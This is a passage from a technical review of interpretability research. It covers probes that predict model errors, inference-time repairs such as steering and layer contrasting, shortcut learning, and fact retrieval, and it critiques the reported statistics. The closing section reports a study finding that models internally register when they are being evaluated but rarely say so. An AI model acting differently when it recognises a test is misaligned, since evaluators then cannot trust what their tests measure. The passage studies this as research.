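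Lizzo and Heck recommend that evaluators state which routes to the information they have tested. The statement also needs a date and a model version, because the results may not hold after the model is changed. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which light fine-tuning, or storing the weights at lower precision, restored supposedly forgotten information. A developer who compresses a model after testing it has therefore not tested the version that users will get.

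### Probes as runtime warnings

A probe could also run alongside a deployed model and warn when an answer is likely to be wrong. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained such probes for six open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The probes used the activations at the first output token to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and their predictions were right about 75% of the time. The questions were trivia from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers a broad range of subjects.

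This result needs a baseline. Averaged over the six models, the classifiers were 74% accurate on each set, while always predicting the more common outcome was 63% accurate on the trivia questions and 62% on MMLU, so the gain was about 11 or 12 points. These figures use the best layer for each model, so they are too high if that layer was chosen using the test questions. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, asking the model how confident it was in its answer worked better than the classifier (AUC 0.78 against 0.65), but the classifier was better for the other five models.

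Accuracy of 75% also doesn't determine how many warnings would be false. That depends on how often the model is wrong and on how the classifier's mistakes divide between right and wrong answers. Suppose the model gives 10,000 answers, 2% of them wrong, and the classifier flags 75% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Then

true alarms: 200 × 0.75 = 150

false alarms: 9,800 × 0.25 = 2,450

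false share: 2,450 / (150 + 2,450) = 94%

The classifier gives about 16 false alarms for every true one. If 30% of the answers were wrong, it would give 2,250 true alarms and 1,750 false ones, so only 44% would be false. Liu and colleagues tested models that were wrong on 25% to 57% of the questions, which is much closer to the second case. Other studies deliberately balance their data. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which is a sensible way to test whether a probe detects anything but is little help in estimating how many alarms a user would see.

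The assumption that the classifier correctly labels 75% of both right and wrong answers is generous. With bell-shaped scores, it implies an AUC of 0.83, but the activation classifiers reached at most 0.77. Raising the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem either. In the example with 2% errors, the classifier could flag only 1.5% of right answers to keep false alarms to 150. At an AUC of 0.77, it would then catch about 14% of wrong answers, or 27 of 200, and 85% of the alarms would be false.

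Simpler signals may work as well as probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length beat both probes in all 20 runs. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a program will pass its tests, and therefore removed the linear effect of length before probing. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding activations to a baseline that included question features and the model's log-probabilities raised the AUC by about 0.05.

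A runtime probe also has to work on the questions users ask. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on trivia and found that they transferred to other datasets better than the baselines did, except on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A developer who relies on such a probe for mathematics would need to train and test it on mathematics problems.

Whether a probe is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. In the example with 2% errors, sending every alarm to a person would mean reviewing 2,600 answers to find 150 errors. If an alarm makes the system search the web or reason for longer, the system does this extra work on 26% of answers and could correct up to 75% of the errors. But the second attempt must rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one, because 2,450 of the 2,600 flagged answers were already right. Getting just 7% of those wrong would create about 170 new errors,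 more than the 150 it could correct.

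## Repairing outputs without retraining

An alarm only indicates that an answer may be wrong, whereas an inference-time repair tries to change the answer by altering the model's activations or output scores but not its weights. The simplest repair is to fit a threshold, which adds a single number to every margin. Others shift the activations along a direction, contrast the last layer with an earlier one, make the model's choice follow a probe, or remove a late component. These repairs make different assumptions about where the right answer is lost, which may be why a repair that works in one model often fails in another.

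### Adding a fixed direction

*Inference-Time Intervention* works best if true and false answers differ in the same way across most questions. To build it, Li and colleagues trained a probe on the output of each attention head to separate true answers from false ones, and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, they took the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. At every token, the method then computes

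new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength, usually 15.

Inference-Time Intervention shifts a model's activations along directions associated with truthful answers. In LLaMA-7B, with directions learned from 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, this raised the main score, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two methods gave 51.4%. The choice of direction matters, since in a separate comparison the truthful directions added 11.8 points and random ones added 0.7.

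The score includes informativeness because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. In Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%. The combined score rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. On three datasets not used to choose the directions, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

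The method adds the same vector for every question. Adding it just before the unembedding would shift every margin by the same amount (ignoring normalisation), as changing the decision threshold would. If the vector is added earlier, later layers can make its effect differ between questions, but the choice of vector still does not depend on which answer the activations encode for the current question.

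This may be one reason why steering is unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better when the training examples' activation differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose the difference between wanted and unwanted behaviour is (3, 0) for half the examples and (−1, 1) for the rest. The steering vector is the average, (1, 0.5). Adding it moves the activations slightly the wrong way for the second half, because (1, 0.5) · (−1, 1) = −0.5.

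### Subtracting an earlier layer

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, relies on late layers adding factual knowledge. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, give the example of a model that must name Olympia, the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is probable at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the late ones. For each new token, the method uses the logit lens to find the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each token by

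score = log(final probability) − log(earlier probability)

and excludes tokens that are less than a tenth as probable as the top one. If "Seattle" has a probability of 50% at both layers and "Olympia" goes from 10% to 40%, their scores are 0 and log 4, or about 1.4, so the model answers "Olympia".

For any two tokens, the formula reduces to

new margin = final margin − earlier margin

DoLa therefore helps only if the right answer's score rises relative to the wrong answer's between the two layers being compared. In the invented letter-counting example, the right answer, "3", scored one point higher than "1" before the last layer and one point lower after it, so DoLa would increase the deficit to two points.

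Chuang and colleagues reported large gains for the first LLaMA models. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the share of probability that LLaMA-7B gave to true answers (the MC2 score) rose from 41% to 64%. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that a scoring error had inflated this result. The original evaluation summed the contrast scores of an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, without first applying a softmax, which can favour or penalise long answers. Correcting the error lowered the score from 64% to 52%.

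Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa on newer models. They picked its best settings on the benchmark itself, which should have favoured the method.

| Model | MC2, unmodified | MC2, DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
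| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

They suggest the method fails because the probabilities of right and wrong answers start to rise at the same layer. Before that layer, neither answer is clearly ahead, so the earlier margin is close to zero and subtracting it changes little.

### Making the choice follow a probe

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, developed a method called KAPPA that computes a different change for each question. They gave models questions with two options and trained two linear probes on the same activations. One predicts which option is right, and the other predicts which option the model will choose. If *k* is the first probe's score, *p* the second's, and *u* the second probe's weights, the update is

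new activation = old activation + (k − p) / |u|² × u

This is the smallest change that makes the second score equal the first. Suppose *k* is 2, *p* is −1 and |u|² is 4. The method adds 0.75 × *u*, which raises *p* by 0.75 × 4 = 3, from −1 to 2. The model should then choose the option that the first probe predicts is right.

The table gives accuracy on two-option versions of three benchmarks: BBH (reasoning), MMLU (broad knowledge) and ARC (science). LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights.

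| | Llama 2 7B: BBH | MMLU | ARC | Qwen2.5 7B: BBH | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50.9 | 63.6 | 74.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 91.9 |
| Fixed steering vector | 50.1 | 63.3 | 74.2 | 71.0 | 81.6 | 92.0 |
| KAPPA at six layers | 70.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| The first probe alone | 72.8 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 94.0 |
| LoRA | 79.2 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 94.6 |

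The fixed vector, modelled on *Inference-Time Intervention*, barely changed accuracy. This is expected if the vector points from one option toward the other, because adding it would favour the same option on every question.

KAPPA's gain on BBH shows that the second probe's direction strongly affects the model's choice. It is weaker evidence that the model encodes an answer it does not use, because the method writes a separately trained classifier's prediction into the activations. Any outside classifier could supply *k*, even one given only the text, and the model's accuracy would probably approach that classifier's. A user could also skip the intervention on these questions and take the probe's answer, which was more accurate in all six tests.

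A repair inside the model is more useful if it also works where a probe can't choose from a list of options. On free-form versions of the questions, KAPPA raised accuracy from 25.0% to 29.1%, while LoRA reached 36.0%. Park and colleagues also applied probes trained on one benchmark to the other two. Of the twelve transfers with six-layer KAPPA, four raised accuracy, two left it unchanged and six lowered it, by up to 2.5 points. LoRA raised accuracy in all twelve. Park and colleagues conclude that the directions generalise "to some extent", but for Llama 2 on BBH the gain fell from about 20 points to at most 4 when the probes came from another benchmark.

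### Steering on medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on a task with more serious consequences, recognising patients who need prompt attention. Physicians judged that 144 of 400 short cases contained a hazard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded to each case in free text, and a keyword search counted a hazard as detected if the response contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". By this measure the model detected 65 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

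The subtraction mixes AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, with sensitivity, which does. Sensitivity also doesn't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100%. The probe and the model can be compared directly on accuracy. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70%, a gap of 26 points.

The probe may also have learned something other than hazards. Half of the cases were vignettes written by a physician, and 132 of these 200 contained a hazard. The other half were real patient messages, and only 12 of those did. Suppose a classifier recognised only the source of a case and ranked written cases above real ones. About 91.7% of the hazards were written cases, compared with 26.6% of the benign cases. Counting ties as half,

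AUROC = 0.917 × 0.734 + ½ × (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) = 0.83

Calling every written case a hazard would be right 80% of the time, which is better than the model. The probe's higher AUROC means it must also separate some cases within a source. But Basu and colleagues report probe results only for all 400 cases together, so it isn't clear how well the probe does this.

Two other details make the gap harder to interpret. The AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the model can have done little clinical reasoning, so much of the signal probably comes from the prompt's wording. The probe also read an average over all the prompt's tokens, so its score doesn't show that the information reached the last token, from which the model starts its response.

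The keyword search also exaggerated the model's failures, because it missed responses that gave suitable advice in other words, such as telling staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search counted 105 hazards as detected instead of 65, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards may be scoring errors. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because the same search is applied to steered and unsteered responses. But steering could still appear to correct a response just by changing "contact the provider" to "call your doctor".

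The table shows what the repairs did to the hazards the models had missed and detected, according to the original search.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
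| Qwen: steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B represents its input partly through 33,732 named concepts, whose values researchers can change to steer its output. Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. But the unmodified model flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases, so it barely distinguished them. Basu and colleagues also found that the hazard concepts barely differed between detected and missed hazards. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether steering can bring out an encoded answer.

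A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Basu and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on 62,662 activations, which is fewer than four activations per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, which isn't very sparse. Raising 20 hazard-related features changed no outputs, and neither did raising random features as a control. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. The intervention may also have been too weak, or may not have taken effect. To find out, they could have increased its strength until even random features changed some outputs.

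The best result came from adding a vector at layer 23 that pointed from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. At strength 5, this vector fixed ten more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke six more than it fixed, so the choice of direction seems to matter. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the researchers describe no separate test cases and ran out of computing time for a random control at strength 10. They also don't report how many of the 256 benign cases became false alarms, so steering could have fixed missed hazards by making the model recommend urgent care more often for everyone, without improving its judgement.

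One fixed direction corrected a minority of the counted errors in one 7-billion-parameter model. This result is narrower than the claim in the paper's title that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors".

### Removing late attention

If a late component causes an error, removing it may work better than adding a vector to counteract it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested this on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the logits of a right answer ("dog") and a wrong one ("frog") in six base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The right answer had the higher logit on 45% to 58% of the negated prompts and on 92% to 97% of the matching prompts without negation.

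In at least 95% of the pairs, adding "not" moved the margin toward the right answer, though often not far enough to change the preference. Zhou and colleagues infer that the models process negation correctly but that another mechanism outweighs the result. The shift is only modest evidence for this, because even a tiny one counts. For example, a model counts as sensitive to negation if "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points without negation and by 5.9 with it.

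To remove late attention, the researchers chose a layer and, from there on, let the last token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful content. The MLPs continued to work. If *A* is what the attention heads of a late layer would normally add and *A₀* is what they add under this restriction, then

new activation = old activation − A + A₀

at that layer. Later layers then compute their own contributions from the changed activation. The table gives each model's accuracy on the negated prompts, where guessing scores 50%, and the points gained from two interventions.

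| | Accuracy, unmodified | Gain from removing late attention | Gain from skipping all late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 45.2% | +20.7 | +16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | +17.3 | +3.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | +16.4 | +10.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | +14.7 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | +8.5 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | +7.8 | +1.8 |

Skipping all late layers, which amounts to reading the answer with the logit lens, helped less than removing only their attention. The late MLPs may therefore help on this task, whereas the counting studies attribute errors to late MLPs. Removing late attention rather than late MLPs also helped in Halawi and colleagues' tests with misleading examples.

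Zhou and colleagues used the same 648 prompts to choose the best layer for each model and to measure the gain, so the gains are somewhat inflated. But accuracy on the prompts without negation stayed close to its original level, so the repair probably did not just damage the models' preferences. The researchers tested no other tasks.

Removal also has to be precise. In Llama 3.1, restricting attention in a few layers around layer 17 improved accuracy, but doing so around layer 14 reduced it sharply. Attention near layer 14 carries information about the negated phrase to the last token. For "not gas", it raises the scores of words like "solid", and in some cases it lowers the scores of words related to the negated concept. In a sentence with "not Europe", lowering the score of "Europe" helps the model answer correctly, so a component that suppresses a word may be needed.

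### What suppressing components contribute

A component that lowers the right answer's score in one experiment may improve predictions on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's score if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This restrains naive copying and improves *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that heads of this type favoured the wrong answer, which the paper explains as a side effect of copy suppression. Removing the head might fix errors on such a task but make the model too confident about repeated words elsewhere.

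Copy suppression also accounts for some self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one and make it look less important than it is. Suppose one head copies a word from the text and adds 4 to the word's logit, and a later head subtracts half of that, leaving a net gain of 2. If researchers remove the first head, the later head has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. In one narrow task, copy suppression explained 39% of the self-repair.

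Compensation of this kind, like the backup attention in *The Hydra Effect*, can make a repair weaker than expected, or even harmful if the compensation exceeds the removed component's effect. For example, if the removed component had lowered the right answer's logit by 2 and a backup then lowers it by 3, the logit ends up 1 lower than before the repair. The late MLPs in that study lower the logit of whichever token is leading, so removing one would tend to strengthen the leading answer even when it is wrong.

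Some neurons can regulate confidence without favouring any answer. In the toy network, the final vector was (5, 2, 4) and the unembedding ignored the third number. But if normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square, the third number affects the size of the logits:

(5, 2, 4) → logits 1.29 and 0.52, margin 0.77

(5, 2, 12) → logits 0.66 and 0.26, margin 0.40

A neuron that adds 8 to the third number halves the margin without changing the answer. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the leading one falls from 68% to 60%. Removing that neuron leaves accuracy on forced choices unchanged but makes the model more confident in its errors. Tests of such removals should therefore measure calibration as well as accuracy.

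### How to judge a repair

A test should count the errors a repair fixes and the correct answers it breaks separately, because the net effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If a repair fixes a share *f* of the errors and breaks a share *b* of the correct answers, it raises accuracy only when

error rate > b / (f + b)

The best steering in the triage study fixed 24% of the missed hazards and broke 6% of the correct detections, so it would fix as many answers as it breaks at an error rate of about 20%. At the same rates, on a task where the model is wrong 10% of the time, steering would fix about 2.4 answers in every hundred and break about 5.5. The counts also need weights when some errors are worse than others, as missing an emergency is worse than recommending an unnecessary call.

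A random control has to change the activations by as much as the repair does. In the triage study, weak steering fixed five cases and broke five, while a random direction of the same strength fixed seven and broke seven. Without the control, the five corrected hazards might have looked like a small success. When a repair removes components, the equivalent control removes the same number of other components at a similar depth. Several random directions or sets of components are better than one, because a single one may help or harm by chance.

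Researchers should choose the layer, direction and strength of a repair on one set of questions, then count the answers it fixes and breaks on another. They should also test the repair on other tasks, including some that the model already does well. For the negation repair, one such task could be copying a name from earlier in the text, which may depend on the attention that the repair removes. Tests of triage should include a realistic share of benign messages. If 6% of messages contain a hazard, as in the real half of the cases, even a small rise in the false alarm rate could add more false alarms than correctly detected hazards.

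Finally, a repair should do better than simpler uses of the same data. Most of these methods need labelled examples to find a direction, train a probe or choose a layer. A user with these examples could instead put them in the prompt, fit a threshold, use the probe's answer directly or fine-tune the model.

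## Training on outputs and its limits

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers changes its weights, so no separate repair has to run each time it answers. This often raises accuracy, but it doesn't always make the model use what it encodes. The usual loss falls whenever the model becomes more likely to give the right answer, even if it does so through a shortcut or a memorised example, which can fail on new questions.

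### How a shortcut can outvote the right feature

The loss used in pretraining and most fine-tuning, called cross-entropy, pushes the right answer's logit up on each training example with a strength of

push = 1 − P(right answer)

The toy network gives "3" a probability of about 5%, so the training push is 0.95 if "3" is right but only 0.05 if "1" is right. Once a model gets its training examples right with high confidence, further training on them therefore changes it little, whether it counts letters or guesses from the length of the word.

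Examples on which the shortcut fails still produce a strong training signal, but they may not force the model to use the right feature, because it can memorise them instead. Consider a hypothetical linear classifier trained on 100 examples. The right feature is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The shortcut is +10 or −10 and matches the label in 95 cases. Each example also has a unique detail of size 10, such as a rare name, that the classifier can use to memorise it.

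*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that training with cross-entropy loss favours the max-margin classifier. Here, that is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The table shows how much each input adds to the right answer's margin under this classifier, in rounded figures.

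| | Right feature | Shortcut | Unique detail | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 typical training examples | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 5 training exceptions | 0.17 | −0.74 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| New typical example | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.91 |
| New exception | 0.17 | −0.74 | 0 | −0.58 |

The classifier fits every training example but gets every new exception wrong. It relies on the shortcut because the shortcut's larger values allow smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the best solution that ignores the shortcut. The paper reports the same pattern in its experiments, where the training loss on the exceptions approached zero even though the model depended on the shortcut.

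*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between how reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily a model can extract it. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), networks tend to learn the easy features first, which leads to an imbalance between features.

The right feature is still among the classifier's inputs, and a probe could read it perfectly, but the classifier gives it too little weight. If 50 of the 100 training examples were exceptions instead of 5, the same calculation would give the shortcut a weight of exactly zero, and the classifier would get all new examples right.

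### Refitting only the last layer

If a trained network encodes the right feature but gives it too little weight, changing the last layer may be enough to correct its answers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this, mainly on image classifiers, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Most birds appear on the matching background, and the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

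The first experiment tested whether the network had learned anything about the birds. Its lowest score on any combination of bird and background was 73.8%. With plain grey backgrounds, its lowest score rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network started from weights trained on a large general image collection, so it may have learned to recognise birds from that collection.

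The repair has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers from each combination.

The new last layer is in effect a probe whose predictions become the model's output. The table shows accuracy on the worst group and on average. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs, and gender is the shortcut. The last two datasets are text, and the researchers used BERT to classify them. In MultiNLI, words like "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other, and in CivilComments, mentions of a religion or other group suggest that a comment is toxic.

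| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because it reflects the training data, where the shortcut usually works. The method roughly matched Group DRO, though Group DRO was 3 points better on MultiNLI. Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst, and it needs group labels for all the training data.

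Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the Waterbirds experiment and applied the method to images of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Their accuracy figures for each combination make it possible to separate ranking from threshold. If the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width, as in the formula applied to Qwen3-0.6B, then

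AUC = Φ((z(accuracy on one class) + z(accuracy on the other)) / √2)

| | First class | Second class | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land | Landbirds, 99.6% → 95.6% | Waterbirds, 72.9% → 92.6% | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Birds on water | Landbirds, 86.5% → 91.3% | Waterbirds, 96.5% → 95.1% | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Skin without a patch | Benign, 94.3% → 77.7% | Malignant, 64.4% → 85.8% | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Skin with a patch | Benign, 100% → 95.8% | Malignant, 65.0% → 98.6% | Not defined before |

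By this estimate, the original network already ranked the birds almost perfectly within each background. The background mainly shifted the threshold, so classifying a bird on land as a waterbird required stronger evidence. Because the shift differs between land and water, no single new threshold could correct it, but the refitted layer removed most of the difference. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' observation that the network's logits on Waterbirds are roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background.

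The refitted layer ranked images of skin without a patch no better than the old one did. It caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms, as a lower threshold would have done. The original training data contained about 7.5 benign images for every malignant one, while the refitting data contained equal numbers. That difference alone would shift the threshold.

The gain on malignant images with a patch may have a different cause. No real images of this kind existed, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images for both refitting and testing. The new layer could have learned that a pasted patch means cancer. That would explain why the layer recognised 98.6% of malignant images with a patch and only 85.8% of those without.

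They also found individual neurons that respond to the lesion when there is no patch, but respond to the patch instead when there is one. Refitting the last layer can raise or lower the weight of such a neuron, but can't separate its responses to the two features.

The right feature may sometimes be hard to decode. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a simple digit at the top and a harder picture below, where the picture determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on images where the two conflicted. A probe could still recover the harder feature when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or truck. Refitting also raised the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture only from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the researchers trained the whole network on images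 with altered textures.

### Facts that a model memorises but can't retrieve

Refitting the output can't help if the answer isn't in the activations when the model has to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how the answer can be missing even when a model has memorised every fact in its training data. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

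The models were trained on biographies of the people in the test but not on questions about them, so the test measures whether they can retrieve a fact without having been trained on the question. The table shows the accuracy of a 124-million-parameter model.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography each, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies, new wording, fixed order | 41% |
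| Five biographies, same sentences, shuffled order | 70% |
| Five biographies, new wording and shuffled order | 96.6% |
| One biography each, with questions about half of the people mixed in | 86.6% |

The 9.7% is an average over the six attributes. Accuracy was 33% on birth dates, which always came right after the name, and averaged about 5% on the other five. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Full fine-tuning gave nearly perfect answers about the people in the fine-tuning questions, so accuracy on the training set didn't reveal the failure.

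Probes help to explain the failure. With one biography per person, a probe at earlier positions predicted the employer with 1% to 2% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Just before the employer's name, its accuracy jumped to 99.5%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the sentences that always preceded it, which a question containing only the person's name doesn't supply. When the wording and order varied, the probe was almost perfect right after the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li let the probes adjust the model's embeddings slightly, so the successes are somewhat weaker evidence than they would be with frozen activations, but the failures are more convincing.

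These results don't show a model that encodes the right answer at the answer position but fails to use it. The weights contain enough to reproduce the biography, but the activations for the question don't encode the answer in a form that a simple classifier can recover, so moving a threshold or refitting the last layer wouldn't help.

Mixing in questions during pretraining largely avoided the problem, but in this experiment questions made up 80% of the entries, far more than in ordinary training data. It may take less work to vary how only some of the facts are presented. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the original biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect, so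 the varied examples probably need to resemble the facts they are meant to help with.

The experiment is old and its models are small, but Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with 20 million people and a model of 1 billion parameters, and cite another study that confirmed their findings in the pretrained Llama 7B. The evidence for the strongest models is indirect. Calderon and colleagues found that these models were worse at recalling rare facts, which probably appear in fewer wordings, but the researchers didn't vary the training data to test whether the number of wordings was the reason.

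### How the gap changes during training

Comparing finished models can't show whether a model learns to encode an answer before it learns to give it. In the preprint *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (September 2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked both abilities through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout pretraining. Each prompt contained six names with assigned tasks, some distracting text, and a question about one name's task. Guessing at random among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time.

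In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, errors fell from 330 of 400 questions at step 1,000 to 272 at the end of pretraining, which raised accuracy from 18% to 32%. Over the same period, the number of errors on which a probe found the right task rose from 75 to 225, or from 23% to 83% of errors. Pretraining on outputs therefore improved the encoding much more than the answers. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probes never did clearly better than guessing.

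The researchers also steered the activations from the task the model chose toward another task. They compared steering toward the right task, toward the task the probe found, and in a random direction.

| Errors corrected by steering toward | 1.4B, step 8,000 | 1.4B, step 143,000 | 6.9B, step 8,000 | 6.9B, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right task | 239 of 298 | 241 of 271 | 98 of 214 | 159 of 182 |
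| The probe's task | 56 of 298 | 174 of 271 | 35 of 214 | 100 of 182 |
| A random direction | 12 of 298 | 21 of 271 | 7 of 214 | 15 of 182 |

At step 8,000, the later layers of the 1.4B model could already produce the right answer when steered toward the right task. The probe-guided repair probably failed then because the probe often picked the wrong task, although the saved data don't allow a direct check. In the 6.9B model, the response to steering toward the right task also improved. The probe-guided repair lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training, counting the correct answers that steering made wrong.

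These results don't show that the failure occurs in the output layer. To test this, the researchers trained one classifier on the final activations and another on the logits of the six candidate tasks. On the errors of the fully trained 1.4B model, the activation classifier was right 14% of the time and the logit classifier 18%. Neither clearly beat random guessing among the six tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the output layer loses information.

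Training after pretraining sometimes helped. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) cut errors on this kind of task from 194 to 58 of 400, and later stages cut them to 48. Probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% during fine-tuning, so the model may have become better at encoding the answer as well as using it. But over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, an Olmo 3 model trained on code fell from 59% to 51% accuracy at recalling one of ten assigned tasks, while a newly fitted probe showed no clear trend. Training that rewards one skill can therefore make a model worse at using information for another. These post-training figures need independent confirmation, because the released files don't include all the data behind them.

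### A stronger signal without a much stronger link

Post-training can also make information easier to decode without making it much more visible in the text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) tested whether models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. The researchers computed a direction from the average difference in activations between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used it to separate benchmark questions from real conversations. They also had GPT-5.4 judge whether the models' reasoning mentioned being tested.

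In the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the direction already separated the two kinds of prompt after pretraining, and it separated them better after supervised fine-tuning. The models still rarely mentioned being tested. In the 7B model, such mentions rose from 0.5% of responses after pretraining to 3.2% in the final reasoning model. The strongest rank correlation at any layer between the internal signal and the judge's score rose from at most 0.05 to about 0.15. Heidari and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens the signal more than it strengthens the link between the signal and what the model writes.

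The correlations are hard to compare because so few responses mention testing. If the judge flags a share *p* of the responses, even a perfect predictor can reach a rank correlation of only

√(3 × p × (1 − p))

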